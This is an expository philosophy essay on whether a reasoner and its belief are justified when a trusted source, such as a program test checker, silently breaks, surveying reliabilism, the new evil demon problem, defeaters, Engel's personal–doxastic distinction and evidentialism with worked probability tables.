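# Sound reasoning from a silently broken source: whether the reasoner, the belief, both or neither is justified

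## What it means to rely on a source that has quietly broken

Nearly every reasoner depends on trusted sources, meaning anything it takes information from without checking each result, such as a thermometer, a database, a test program or a colleague. In a silent failure, such a source keeps giving results in the usual form, with no error message, though the results are no longer reliable. A reasoner who doesn't notice the failure may still reason well from those results. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting beliefs are justified, and about whether that is the same question as whether the reasoner is justified.

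Suppose an agent, which could be software or a human developer, has to decide which computer programs to accept. It runs each program through a test checker and believes the program is correct if the checker passes it. Suppose also that 70% of the programs are correct, and that the checker, when it works properly, passes 98% of the correct programs and 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 700 are correct and 686 of those pass, while 300 are faulty and 15 of those pass. So 701 programs pass, and 97.9% of them are correct.

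One night a fault makes the checker pass every program. All 1,000 programs now pass, and 700 of them (70%) are correct, the same share the agent would have got by accepting every program unread. Before the fault, a correct program was 19.6 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one (98% against 5%). Now both are equally likely to pass, so a pass gives no information about whether a program is correct.

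The agent still reasons that the checker passed this program, that programs the checker passes are nearly always correct, and that this program is therefore almost certainly correct. The agent has a long record supporting the second premise, which was true yesterday but is now false.

### The reasoner, the reasoning, the belief and its truth

We can assess four things in this story that people ordinarily don't distinguish. The first is whether the reasoner was careful with the information it had. The second is whether its premises support its conclusion, which they do here both before and after the fault. The third is whether the belief that this program is correct is itself justified, which may depend on how the belief was formed. The fourth is whether that belief is true.

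Truth is the easiest of these to separate from the rest. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a stopped clock, believing it is going, at the moment it happens to show the right time. They get a true belief about the time without knowing the time. Similarly, the broken checker is right about seven programs in ten only because seven in ten were correct before anyone tested them. Conversely, even the working checker lets through 15 faulty programs in every 701, and few philosophers would call the agent's beliefs about those 15 unjustified merely because they are false. Philosophers still disagree about whether a belief from a broken source is justified, whether the reasoner is, and how far the two can differ.

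### Reliability, internal duplicates and defeaters

The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the share of the beliefs it produces, in a stated range of circumstances, that are true. Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified when the process that produced it is reliable. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reached this theory by comparing bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, which tend to produce error, with good ones, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, which tend to produce truth. The theory also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. A belief that one has seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look at 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away, because a good look at close range produces true beliefs more often.

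Goldman allows for justified false beliefs, so a process need not be perfectly reliable to justify a belief, but he leaves the threshold vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes it as presumably "quite a lot greater" than one half. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether 70% is enough. Still, an agent that gets 70% while reasoning as if it were getting 97.9% has plainly lost something.

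Because even excellent reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, Goldman sets two conditions for a belief reached by inference to be justified. The reasoning must be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true, and the premises must themselves be justified beliefs. The agent's inference easily meets the first condition, so the justification of its conclusion depends on whether it was justified in believing that the checker's passes are nearly always correct. Goldman considered a related case, in which someone reasons impeccably from beliefs that include some unjustified ones. He found it tempting to say that "the person" is justified, having done as well as could be expected, but he set this sort of justification aside as less closely tied to knowledge. The checker case is harder because the agent had excellent support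 for the premise that turned out to be false.

A process can be more reliable at one time than at another, so reliabilists have to say which period counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Matthew Frise with pressing this point against them. Forming beliefs from the weather forecast, for example, works better now than it did twenty years ago. Suppose the checker has judged 10,000 programs and was broken for the last 100. About 97.5% of the programs it passed over its whole history were correct, but the figure is 70% for those it passed since the fault. A reliabilist who averages over the whole record will call the agent's latest belief well formed, but one who considers only the checker's current reliability may not.

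Process reliabilism is a form of externalism, which differs from internalism in how it can treat duplicates. Two copies of the agent could be alike in everything they have experienced, remembered and concluded. Each submits the same correct program and sees a pass, but one copy's checker works and the other's broke last night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* defines internalism as the view that the same things are justified for any two internal duplicates. Some internalists take "internal" to cover a thinker's whole mental life, others only what the thinker can find by reflection. On either reading, the same beliefs are justified for both copies, because only their checkers differ. Externalists deny that justification depends on internal matters alone, so they can treat the copies differently, but they don't have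 to.

Another tool is the defeater, which Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* defines broadly as a consideration that reduces or removes the justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who spoons from a bowl marked "sugar" into their coffee, tastes it, and finds that the bowl held salt. Their belief that the bowl held sugar was justified until the first sip.

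Philosophers use "defeater" for two different things, and a silent failure involves only one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates both with widgets that look blue under a blue lamp. The fact that the lamp is on can stop an observer's justified true belief about a widget's colour from being knowledge, even if the observer has no inkling of it. If the observer comes to believe that the lamp is on, that new belief removes or weakens the justification itself. When the checker breaks silently, the damaging fact is present but nothing changes in the agent's mind. So the agent does not know that a passed program is correct, even when it is. The fact alone does not settle whether the agent's belief is still justified.

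A reason to distrust a source can make a belief unjustified even when the source is reliable. In an example of Goldman's, Jones has accurate memories of being seven years old, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him a made-up story that his memories of that year are false. Jones keeps believing his memories. His beliefs are unjustified even though his memory is reliable, which is nearly the reverse of the checker case. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief if they had used it. He had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and thinking through what it implies, and he denied that a believer must always gather more. An agent that has simply never re-tested its checker does not obviously violate this condition.

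### The new evil demon problem

The puzzle about the checker is a local version of a general one. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) imagined that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made human perception, memory and inference unreliable without anyone noticing. Everyone's experiences and reasoning would be the same as if this had not happened. Reliabilism implies that the resulting beliefs are unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen found this unacceptable because, in their view, justification is an evaluation of how well people have pursued their aims as believers, and the demon's victims have pursued theirs as well as anyone. A note to their paper credits the criticism of reliabilism to Stewart Cohen, who developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984).

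Descartes used a deceiving demon to ask whether anyone knows anything about the outside world. The new evil demon problem assumes that people do, and concerns whether someone who is systematically deceived still has justified beliefs. Graham illustrates it with two characters in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her psychological duplicate, but she floats in a vat of nutrients while a computer gives her the same perceptions as Norma. Almost everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way to find out.

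The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* reduces the case against reliabilism to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that deceived counterparts such as Vicki are no less justified in their beliefs than ordinary people are. The second is that the processes that produce the counterparts' beliefs are wholly unreliable. So, assuming that ordinary people's beliefs are justified, a belief can be justified even if an unreliable process produced it. The second premise seems simply to describe the case, though some reliabilists reply that reliability should be measured elsewhere. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which rests on intuition. Cohen defends it, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, by arguing that someone whose belief fits the available evidence is not responsible for circumstances beyond their knowledge. Critics answer that people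 often break a rule without being to blame for it, so lack of blame does not show that the deceived person's beliefs are justified. Even Lehrer and Cohen granted that there is "some reason" to say that deceived people are not as well justified as they think.

Two variants of the demon case are closer to the case of the broken checker. In one, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lives in an ordinary environment for thirty years, and the demon starts deceiving her the day after her thirtieth birthday. Like the agent, she has a long record of success followed by a change she cannot detect. In the other, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a person unknowingly wanders into a place where illusions occur naturally, for instance because a fine dust distorts the light. Burge thinks her beliefs do not lose their warrant just because she walked in. But as Graham observes, anyone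 who says this has already taken a side on Vicki, whose vat is only a more systematic illusion. Similarly, a reader who finds it obvious that the agent's belief stays justified has an intuition about a small-scale demon case, but has not yet given an argument for it.

Not every verdict about Vicki automatically applies to the agent, either. She is deceived about everything she perceives, whereas the agent has lost one source out of many. It still correctly reads the checker's output and remembers the checker's record, and it has other ways to learn about programs, such as running them. This matters especially to reliabilists, because it is far from clear that any of the agent's own processes has become unreliable.

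The agent could also, in principle, find out whether its checker is broken by writing two programs it knows to be faulty and submitting them. A working checker would pass both about one time in 400, if its errors are independent of each other, while the broken one is certain to pass both. Vicki has no such test, because any instrument she picked up would be part of the illusion. So someone could consistently hold that Vicki is fully justified and the agent is not, if the agent ought to have run the test. When a reasoner should check its sources is a separate question from what to say about a reasoner that has checked enough and whose source was still broken.

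### Two meanings of "doxastic justification"

Much confusion in this area comes from the term "doxastic justification", which is commonly contrasted with "propositional justification". Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace the distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978. Propositional justification is having good enough reasons to believe something, whether or not one believes it. Someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has it for the claim that Simon is probably home, even if she never considers that claim. Doxastic justification, in this common sense, also requires that she believe the claim because of those reasons. A juror with ample evidence of guilt lacks doxastic justification if she trusts the evidence only because the tea leaves told her to. Goldman made a similar distinction with the terms "ex ante"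 and "ex post".

The philosopher Mylan Engel distinguishes personal justification from doxastic justification. Personal justification belongs to a person (or other reasoner) who has formed a belief responsibly, given what they had to go on. Doxastic justification, in his sense, belongs to the belief itself and depends on whether the belief is objectively likely to be true.

The two uses of "doxastic justification" can give opposite answers about the agent, which holds its belief because of a long record and a pass. If those reasons are good enough, the belief has doxastic justification in the usual sense. In Engel's sense it may well have none, since the pass no longer makes the program any likelier to be correct. Two philosophers could therefore contradict each other about whether the belief is justified only because they use the term differently. From here on, "doxastic justification" has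 Engel's sense.

"Personal justification" also has two meanings. Lehrer and Cohen explain that, for Keith Lehrer, a belief is personally justified when it coheres with what the person actually accepts. It has "verific" justification only if it would still cohere after every error was removed from what the person accepts. The agent's belief is personally justified in Lehrer's sense, but it lacks verific justification because it no longer coheres once the claim that the checker works is removed. Engel's notion of personal justification often leads to the same verdict as Lehrer's, but it depends on responsible conduct rather than coherence.

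Philosophers take four competing positions on the agent and its broken checker. Engel and Kent Bach's distinction supports the view that the agent is justified in believing that the program is correct, but its belief is not justified. Internalists who side with Cohen hold that the belief is justified too, because it fits all the evidence the agent had. Clayton Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson count only knowledge as justified belief, so they must say that the belief is unjustified and that the agent at most has an excuse. Burge and Graham hold that a belief's standing depends on how well its source works in normal circumstances, so applying their view to a checker requires first deciding what its normal circumstances are.

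## The view that the reasoner is justified but the belief is not

Kent Bach proposed this view in "A Rationale for Reliabilism" (1985) to defend reliabilism against the demon cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bach agreed that deceived people are no less justified than anyone else, because they reason just as well and as carefully. But he thought this intuition was about the people and not about their beliefs. Reliabilism is a theory of when beliefs are justified, so a reliabilist can accept the intuition and still hold that the deceived people's beliefs are unjustified. By the same reasoning, the agent with the broken checker can be justified even though its belief is not.

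Bach agreed with Goldman that only the belief's justification matters for knowledge. Bach applied this view to Norman, a character in an example by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. Bach concluded that Norman knows where the President is, even though he has no reason for his belief.

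### The equivalence thesis

Engel (1988), in *Personal and doxastic variants of epistemic justification*, drew the same distinction. He apparently hadn't read Bach, since he wrote that every epistemologist he knew of had conflated the two kinds of justification. He collected fifteen claims that philosophers had made about justification, several of which contradict each other. For example, some philosophers held that people can always tell by reflection whether their beliefs are justified, while others held that they often can't. Philosophers also disagreed about whether justification had a built-in connection to truth. Engel concluded that no single concept could do everything philosophers wanted justification to do.

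He traced much of the trouble to two ways of stating that knowledge requires justification. Let S be any person and p any claim. One version is that S knows that p only if S is justified in believing that p. The other is that S knows that p only if S's belief that p is justified. Anyone who treats these as interchangeable accepts what Engel calls the equivalence thesis:

> S is justified in believing that p if and only if S's belief that p is justified.

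Most philosophers assumed that calling a person justified and calling their belief justified were interchangeable, but Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, said that he would speak "indifferently" of either. Engel noticed that when philosophers stated their theories carefully, internalists such as Keith Lehrer and John Pollock tended to write about when a person is justified, whereas the externalist Goldman set out to explain when a belief is. The pattern was not perfect, but Engel suspected that the two camps had mostly been answering different questions.

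Engel's main argument against the equivalence thesis is that one side of it evaluates a person and the other evaluates a belief. This difference isn't enough on its own, because statements about different things can still be true in exactly the same cases, as "Ann is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ann's child" are. Engel also needs a case in which the person and the belief get different verdicts, and he takes one from basketball.

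Nancy is a fan of the Arizona Wildcats. Midway through the 1987–88 season, she comes to believe that they will win their conference. She bases this on their excellent record, which includes wins over every other team in the conference by an average of 29 points. But she also believes that astrology is completely reliable, and she has read in that day's horoscope that her favourite team will not win. She ignores it. Engel concludes that her belief is justified, because it rests on good evidence, but that Nancy is not justified, because she disregards what she herself takes to be conclusive evidence against it.

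In the checker example, the agent is supposed to be justified and its belief not. Nancy's case is the reverse, but it is contestable because many philosophers would say her faith in her horoscope is a defeater. That would make her belief unjustified too, as in Goldman's example of Jones and his childhood memories.

Engel also argued from ethics, where philosophers routinely judge agents and actions separately. On a broadly Kantian view, an agent deserves moral credit for acting from a sense of duty, whereas an action is right if it passes a test such as whether everyone could act on the same principle. So someone can do the wrong thing from a good motive, or the right thing from a bad one. Engel saw that this does not refute the equivalence thesis, because the corresponding point about belief is only that a responsible believer can be mistaken, which everyone accepts. The closest moral counterpart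 to the thesis is the claim that an agent is justified in doing something if and only if the action is justified. Engel expected most ethicists to reject that claim, and inferred that we should be suspicious of the equivalence thesis too.

The inference is only as strong as the moral judgement behind it. Someone who thinks that a well-meaning wrongdoer merely has an excuse will deny that the agent was justified. Engel seems to have expected some readers to remain unconvinced, because he asked them to accept his distinction provisionally as a stipulation and to judge it by how useful it proves.

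A note in the dissertation describes a case very close to the checker example. Engel imagines someone who forms a belief by an unreliable process that everyone, including her, believes is perfectly reliable. He says that we could hardly fault her and that she has formed her belief impeccably, but that knowledge requires actual justification, not just what people count as justification. At this stage he held, with some refinements, that a belief is doxastically justified when reliable psychological processes produce it. In *Personal and doxastic justification in epistemology*, Engel (1992) repeated the argument against the equivalence thesis and again defended a reliabilist account of justified belief.

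### Engel's later definitions

By 2021 Engel had given up process reliabilism, partly because of the generality problem: a single act of forming a belief belongs to many types of process, some more reliable than others. The agent's latest belief, for example, comes from consulting a test checker, consulting this particular checker, and consulting this checker since last night. Engel came to think there was no principled way to pick the type that counts. He had also come to agree with internalists that a belief is justified only if the believer has a reason for it, so Norman's clairvoyance is not enough. He therefore began to assess how reliable the believer's own reason was as a sign of the truth, rather than how reliable the process was.

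His new definition of personal justification has three clauses. S is personally justified in believing that p if and only if:

1. S bases the belief on an internal reason, R, for thinking that p;
2. R is one of S's experiences or beliefs; and
3. R is ultimately undefeated for S.

An internal reason is a state of mind that S can access and that supports p. It is ultimately undefeated if S has no defeater for it, or if other things S has to go on defeat every such defeater. Engel recognizes three kinds of defeater, and the agent could have come across any of them. Seeing the program crash would have given it a reason to think the program was faulty (a rebutting defeater). Hearing that the checker was passing everything would have given it a reason to think that a pass no longer supports anything (an undercutting defeater). Learning that it had misread "fail" as "pass" would have given it a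 reason to think that R itself was false (a negating defeater).

Doxastic justification adds a connection to the outside world. S's belief that p is doxastically justified if and only if:

1. S bases it on an ultimately undefeated internal reason, R;
2. R is a reliable indicator of p, so that in all or very nearly all the close situations where S has R, p is true; and
3. R is either an experience or a belief that S knows to be true.

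A close situation is one that could easily have come about. Philosophers usually call these "nearby possible worlds".

Engel needs the third clause because a reason can be a reliable indicator by accident. Suppose Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith knows nothing about Guinevere, but he infers "Either Jones owns a Ford or Guinevere will not win a Grammy" from "Jones owns a Ford". Guinevere has no musical talent, so she wouldn't win a Grammy in any close situation. Smith's conclusion is therefore true in every close situation where he has his reason, but the reason is false and has nothing to do with why the conclusion is true. The third clause correctly implies that his belief is not doxastically justified.

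Under these two definitions, the demon's victims are justified but their beliefs are not. Engel imagines a twin in a demon's world who has exactly the sensations Engel has when drinking a cup of coffee. The twin is just as personally justified as Engel in believing that he is drinking coffee. But those sensations don't indicate coffee in the twin's world, so his belief is not doxastically justified. Engel now holds that knowledge requires both kinds of justification. In 1988 he held that ordinary knowledge requires only the doxastic kind, though a lack of personal justification could undermine it.

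The new definitions also prevent his original example from counting against the equivalence thesis. Any belief that meets the conditions for doxastic justification also meets those for personal justification, so no one can have a justified belief without being justified in holding it. If Nancy's horoscope defeats her reason, neither she nor her belief is justified. If it doesn't, she is personally justified. The thesis can now fail only if a justified person holds an unjustified belief, as the checker example requires.

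### Applying the definitions to the checker

The agent easily qualifies for personal justification. It has a reason, bases its belief on that reason, and has no defeater, since the failure is silent. Engel's definition may be too broad, though. He describes personal justification as forming beliefs responsibly, but his clauses cover only the defeaters a person actually has. An agent that carefully avoided testing its checker, so as never to find a problem, would also satisfy them.

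Doxastic justification depends on what the agent's reason is. In the example, the agent reasons from the premise that programs the checker passes are nearly always correct. That premise has been false since last night, and nobody can know something false, so the belief fails the third clause. If the agent's reason is instead only that the checker passed this program, perhaps together with the fact that its past passes were nearly always right, then the agent knows the reason and the belief satisfies the third clause. Whether the belief is justified then depends on whether a pass is a reliable indicator that a program is correct.

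To apply that test, we also have to decide which situations are close. If we hold the program's text and specification fixed, a correct program is correct in every situation, so any reason, even a coin toss, would count as a reliable indicator. Engel recognizes this difficulty for necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, and handles it with a separate condition on knowledge, that S must be able to tell reliably what R is a reason for. For the checker, it is more natural to include situations in which someone submitted a different program from the same supply. The proportions from the original example then apply. The working checker's 97.9% may be near enough to "very nearly all", though Engel gives no figure, but the broken checker's 70% is not.

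The table applies both versions of the reason to five cases. In every row but the last, 70% of the submitted programs are correct, as before. In the last column, "works" means that the checker is working on this program.

| Case | Correct programs among those passed in close situations | Belief justified if the reason is "the checker passed it"? | Belief justified if the reason is "the checker passed it and works"? |
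|---|---|---|---|
| The checker works | 97.9% | Yes, if 97.9% is enough | Yes, if 97.9% is enough |
| It broke last night and passes everything | 70% | No | No |
| It broke a moment ago, by a chance event that fails to happen in half the close situations | 81.5% | No | No |
| It wrongly passes everything for one program in 100, chosen at random, including this one | 97.5% | Yes, if 97.5% is enough | No |
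| It is broken, but 99.9% of submitted programs are correct | 99.9% | Yes | No |

The fourth row describes an intermittent fault. On this occasion the checker would have passed the program whatever was in it, so the pass was worthless. But the checker works in nearly all close situations, so a pass is still a good sign that a program is correct. The agent's belief is doxastically justified despite the fault if its reason is only that the checker passed the program, but not if its reason includes the claim that the checker is working, because that claim is false.

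Something similar happens when the fault is very recent. Suppose a random electrical event broke the checker one second ago and could easily not have happened. If at least 95% of the passed programs in close situations must be correct, the checker can be broken in about 7% of those situations before the belief loses its justification. Whether it is broken in more than 7% depends on how easily the event could have failed to happen, and on whether situations where it didn't happen still count as close an hour or a month later. If those situations gradually become more distant, the agent's beliefs will lose their doxastic justification some time after the checker breaks. If the checker must be in its actual state in every close situation, they lose it at once. Engel doesn't specify which notion of closeness applies.

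Engel's treatment of another example suggests that he would consider more than whether the checker actually works. Henrietta looks at a real red barn in a county full of fake barns, all of them red. Engel says that she does not know it is a barn, because looking like a red barn is not a reliable sign of being one there, even though nothing is wrong with her eyes or with the barn. By the same reasoning, an agent with a working checker could lack a doxastically justified belief because it could easily have used one of several broken checkers nearby.

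The last row of the table is the hardest to accept, because the broken checker's pass is worthless, yet the belief counts as justified on the simpler version of the reason only because so few of the programs are faulty. This favours including "and it works" in the reason, as does the fact that a pass gives the agent no support unless it has some grounds for trusting the checker. But on the fuller version, a single undetected glitch, however rare, would make a belief unjustified, and the agent would need to know that its checker was working before its belief could be justified at all. Engel's definitions therefore clearly give the split verdict when a fault is lasting and many programs are faulty, but for brief or rare faults the verdict depends on choices that he leaves open.

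### Can a justified person hold an unjustified belief?

Jonathan Kvanvig and Chris Menzel argued in 1990 that it is logically impossible for the reasoner to be justified in believing something when the belief is not justified. They proposed that to say S is justified in believing that p is to say that S has the property of being someone whose believing that p is justified. This seems to respect the idea that we are assessing a person, since the property belongs to the person, but S can have it only if S's believing that p is justified. So if the agent is justified in believing that the program is correct, its belief is justified too.

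Littlejohn (2009), in *The Externalist's Demon*, replies that this analysis misses the point of the distinction. On the analysis, a person is justified just by having a justified belief, whereas Bach and Engel wanted to assess the person directly. He also argues that the reasoning would prove too much, because it would apply to any word that describes both people and what they do. A man who knocks over a small child while rushing through a crowded market is responsible for knocking the child down, but it doesn't follow that his knocking the child down was responsible.

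Kvanvig and Menzel could set that example aside, because "responsible" means "to blame" in the first statement and "conscientious" in the second. Other words do fit their pattern, such as "hasty", since someone who was hasty in deciding made a hasty decision. Littlejohn has a better example, in which the meaning stays the same. A conscientious person has to choose between two conflicting duties, in a case where reasonable people could disagree, and through no fault of her own she chooses wrongly. She is beyond criticism even though her decision is not. So a term can apply, in the same sense, to a person and not to what she does. Kvanvig and Menzel therefore can't get their conclusion from logic alone, though "justified" may still work like "hasty" and not like "beyond criticism".

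Kvanvig later put the argument in the lambda calculus, a formal system that can turn a statement about someone into a property that person has. He wanted to block a quick argument for virtue epistemology, which puts the qualities of believers at the centre of the theory of knowledge. Salim (2022), in *Kvanvig on Reducing Personal to Doxastic Justification*, objects that Kvanvig's translation leaves out part of the ordinary claim about the person and adds something to it. The translation seems to be the right target, because the conclusion follows trivially once "S is justified in believing that p" has been translated as "S is someone whose believing that p is justified".

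Another worry is that the split verdict sounds like a contradiction. If the agent announced, "I am justified in believing that this program is correct, but there is no justification for believing it", we would be puzzled. Littlejohn agrees that nobody could truthfully say this about themselves. He thinks the verdict could still be true, because it sounds much better in the third person. In his example, a detective called Cooper believes that he will soon catch a killer. One person defends him by saying that anyone in his position would find his leads promising. Another, who knows how much people in the town are hiding, says that there isn't really any justification for expecting an arrest, though Cooper is no fool. These two people need not be disagreeing.

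In the checker case, likewise, an engineer who knows about the fault can say that the agent is justified and its belief isn't. The agent can say so only in the past tense, after it has found out about the fault. If it came to think its present belief was unjustified, it would have a defeater and would no longer be personally justified in holding it. The view itself therefore predicts that nobody could truthfully say this about their own present belief, so the awkwardness of saying it is no evidence against the view.

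The philosopher Colin McGinn objects for the opposite reason. Kvanvig and Menzel explain a person's justification in terms of the belief's, whereas McGinn, in *Epistemology Personalized*, treats the person's justification as basic. He holds that justification is a relation between evidence, a belief and a person, and that its basic ascription is "S is justified in believing that p". In his view, a mental state cannot be justified by itself, just as it cannot be careful or careless. When we call a belief justified, we are loosely saying that there are people who are justified in holding it. The agent's belief would then be justified simply because the agent is.

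McGinn allows that a person's belief can be justified when the person isn't, if she formed it irrationally but other people have good evidence for it. But this is only because "the belief" here means a claim that several people can believe, not her own state of believing it. Bach and Engel are interested in the individual state and how it connects to the facts. McGinn may be right that "justified" is an odd word for a state with a good connection of this sort, but the connection could still exist and matter, and Engel could give it another name.

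### How much of the dispute is about words

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "justified", everyone can agree that the agent handled its information well and that a pass no longer indicates whether a program is correct. The arguments with Kvanvig, Menzel and McGinn are mostly about how to describe those two facts, and no fact about the agent, the checker or the programs depends on how they are settled.

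The two assessments are still worth keeping apart because they matter for different decisions. Suppose the engineers discover that the checker was broken for its last 100 programs. They should withdraw the agent's conclusions about all 100 and retest the programs, but they have no reason so far to change how the agent reasons. If the checker had been working and the agent had ignored its output, they would have had to fix the agent. Anyone who wants to build on the agent's conclusions also needs to know how likely they are to be true, and the agent's carefulness alone can't settle that.

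Bach and Engel also have a real disagreement about knowledge. Bach thinks Norman knows where the President is, and Engel now thinks he doesn't, because Norman has no reason for his belief. But this makes no difference in the case of the broken checker, at least when the fault is lasting, because both require the belief to be reliably connected to the truth, and the agent's belief isn't.

The dispute with internalists is harder to dissolve. Engel says that internalists have been talking about persons rather than beliefs. Cohen's defence of the deceived believer gives this some support, since it appeals to what the believer is responsible for. But an internalist can also claim that the belief itself fits the evidence, and Engel's distinction would then leave the original disagreement in place. *Engel on Internalism & Externalism in Epistemology* (1998) raises difficulties for his claim that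 there are two kinds of justification and for his explanation of what concerns internalists.

Littlejohn argues that unreliability is a defect in the belief's own justification. In the example, a demon systematically deceives Audrey's counterpart, also called Cooper. Audrey thinks that if her reasons for believing she has hands are no better than his, she shouldn't believe it. Since she obviously should believe it, her reasons must be better than his, even though they can't tell their situations apart. Similarly, an agent might think that if its reasons for accepting a program are no better than those of a copy with a broken checker, it shouldn't accept the program.

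An internalist has a good answer to this. If Audrey or the agent learned that their reasons were no better than those of someone who is always deceived, they would gain a defeater and should stop believing. That doesn't show that their beliefs were unjustified before they learned it. Littlejohn's example makes it plausible that we value a real connection to the truth, but internalists can agree and say that this connection is part of what turns a justified belief into knowledge.

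The agent's status is open to challenge too. Littlejohn holds that a reasonable and competent agent who has a proper excuse for a belief is thereby justified in holding it. On his version of the view, calling the agent justified means little more than that the agent has such an excuse. Engel's version requires a positive reason that supports the belief and is not defeated by anything the agent has to go on. Only Engel's version clearly gives a justified agent more credit than an excused one.

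## The view that the belief is justified too

Internalists think that the two copies of the agent, one with a working checker and one whose checker broke last night, have exactly as much reason as each other to believe that the program is correct. They conclude that if the first copy's belief is justified, the second's is too.

The philosopher Michael Huemer generalizes this thought in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He argues that if everything relevant seems the same to someone in two cases, rationality can't require them to accept a claim in one and withhold judgement in the other. Externalists reply that people can't always tell whether they are following a rule. For example, someone who shouldn't turn up a radio that is already too loud may be unsure whether it is too loud. Internalists therefore need a reason to think justification is different, and they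 have offered several.

### Cohen's argument from responsibility

Cohen defends the demon's victims by arguing that nobody is responsible for circumstances beyond their knowledge. This defence relies on the idea that justification is normative, so that to call a belief unjustified is to criticize it. The agent doesn't know about the fault in its checker, so the fault can't count against its belief.

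One way to spell this out uses three premises. Reasoners who are internally alike and form the same beliefs in the same ways are equally blameless. Someone who is blameless for a belief broke no duty in forming it. If someone broke no duty in forming a belief, the belief is justified. The copy with the working checker is blameless, so the other copy is too, and both beliefs are justified.

The step from being blameless to having done one's duty is the weakest, because people can break rules without being to blame. Even some internalists reject it. In *Internalism Re-explained*, Wedgwood contrasts killing in self-defence, which may be justified, with killing because of insanity, which is at most excused. He thinks a justified belief is like the killing in self-defence, so blamelessness alone can't justify it.

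The claim that internal duplicates are equally blameless is also doubtful. Two agents might have the same vague impression that someone vetted their checker, one because it read the test report and the other because it skimmed an advertisement. If both have forgotten where the impression came from, they are now internal duplicates, but only the one that skimmed the advertisement was careless.

Cohen treats "justified" and "rational" as essentially synonyms, so he could also argue that the agent's belief is justified because it is hard to find anything irrational in it. Bach, Engel and Goldman could agree that the belief is rational without agreeing that it is justified, because they all said that their theories of justification were not theories of rational belief.

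As a compromise, Goldman later proposed that deceived people's beliefs are "weakly" justified, meaning blameless but unreliably formed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour answered that deceived people seem at least as justified as we are, so a lesser grade of justification doesn't capture the intuition.

### Evidentialism

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defend a version of internalism that doesn't depend on responsibility. They hold that believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgement is justified for someone at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence they have then. For example, nobody has evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is odd or even, so everyone should suspend judgement.

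They call a belief "well-founded" if it is justified and the person bases it on evidence that it fits, without leaving out other evidence the person has that would change the verdict. If an agent had an excellent record for its checker but accepted a program because it liked the program's name, its belief would be justified but not well-founded. Well-foundedness is close to doxastic justification in the usual sense of the term, though not in Engel's.

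Engel suspected that internalists had really been assessing persons, but Feldman and Conee explicitly deny that they are. They say that a paranoid man who can't help believing that someone is spying on him isn't to blame, but that his belief is unjustified because he has no evidence for it. They also discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a conceited young physicist who pays no attention to a colleague's devastating objection. If he is too absorbed in admiring his own paper to notice that anyone is objecting, his evidence hasn't changed, so whatever the faults in his character, his belief in his theory is as justified as it was before.

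Feldman and Conee therefore separate the person from the belief as firmly as Engel does, yet on their theory the belief from the broken checker is still justified, so Engel's diagnosis doesn't fit them. However, they have to accept that an agent that irresponsibly avoided testing its checker could also have justified beliefs.

### What evidence a tool's user has

The agent's evidence includes the checker's output, its track record and the absence of warnings. The output supports very little by itself. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) describe a novice and an expert who get the same good look at a woodpecker. Only the expert is justified in believing it is a woodpecker, because the novice doesn't know what woodpeckers look like. Similarly, a pass is good evidence only for someone who has reason to think that programs that pass are usually correct.

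For the agent, those grounds are mostly past cases in which the checker passed a program and someone then ran it and found that it worked. Documentation and other users' reports can add to them. A log of earlier passes alone would not be enough, because a worthless checker could have produced one too.

The absence of a warning is evidence that the checker is working only to the extent that a faulty checker would tend to give one. Suppose the checker was working yesterday and, on the agent's evidence, had a 1 in 100 chance of developing a fault overnight, and that nine faults in ten would produce an error message. If there is no message, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 in 1,000. The lack of a message can't reduce it further, because the remaining possible faults are those that produce no message.

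The agent can now work out how strongly its evidence supports the claim that a passed program is correct. Imagine a million agents with this same evidence, each submitting one program:

| | Agents | Programs passed | Correct programs among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker works | 999,000 | 700,299 | 685,314 (97.9%) |
| Checker has silently broken | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 701,299 | 686,014 (97.8%) |

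An agent that sees a pass can't tell which row it is in, so it should be about 98% confident that its program is correct. This doesn't depend much on the assumed chance of a silent failure. If that chance were 1 in 100, the agent should still be 97.5% confident.

The right degree of confidence for an agent can be 98% even if its checker is right only 70% of the time, because that is what its evidence supports. *Why Does Justification Matter?* (Weiner 2005) describes a comparable case in which many people have each watched a die come up six on two-thirds of its rolls. On their evidence, the chance of a six on the next roll is close to two-thirds. For some of them, the die is fair and has had a freak run, or someone has just swapped it for another. These facts affect how often they will see a six, but not what their evidence supports.

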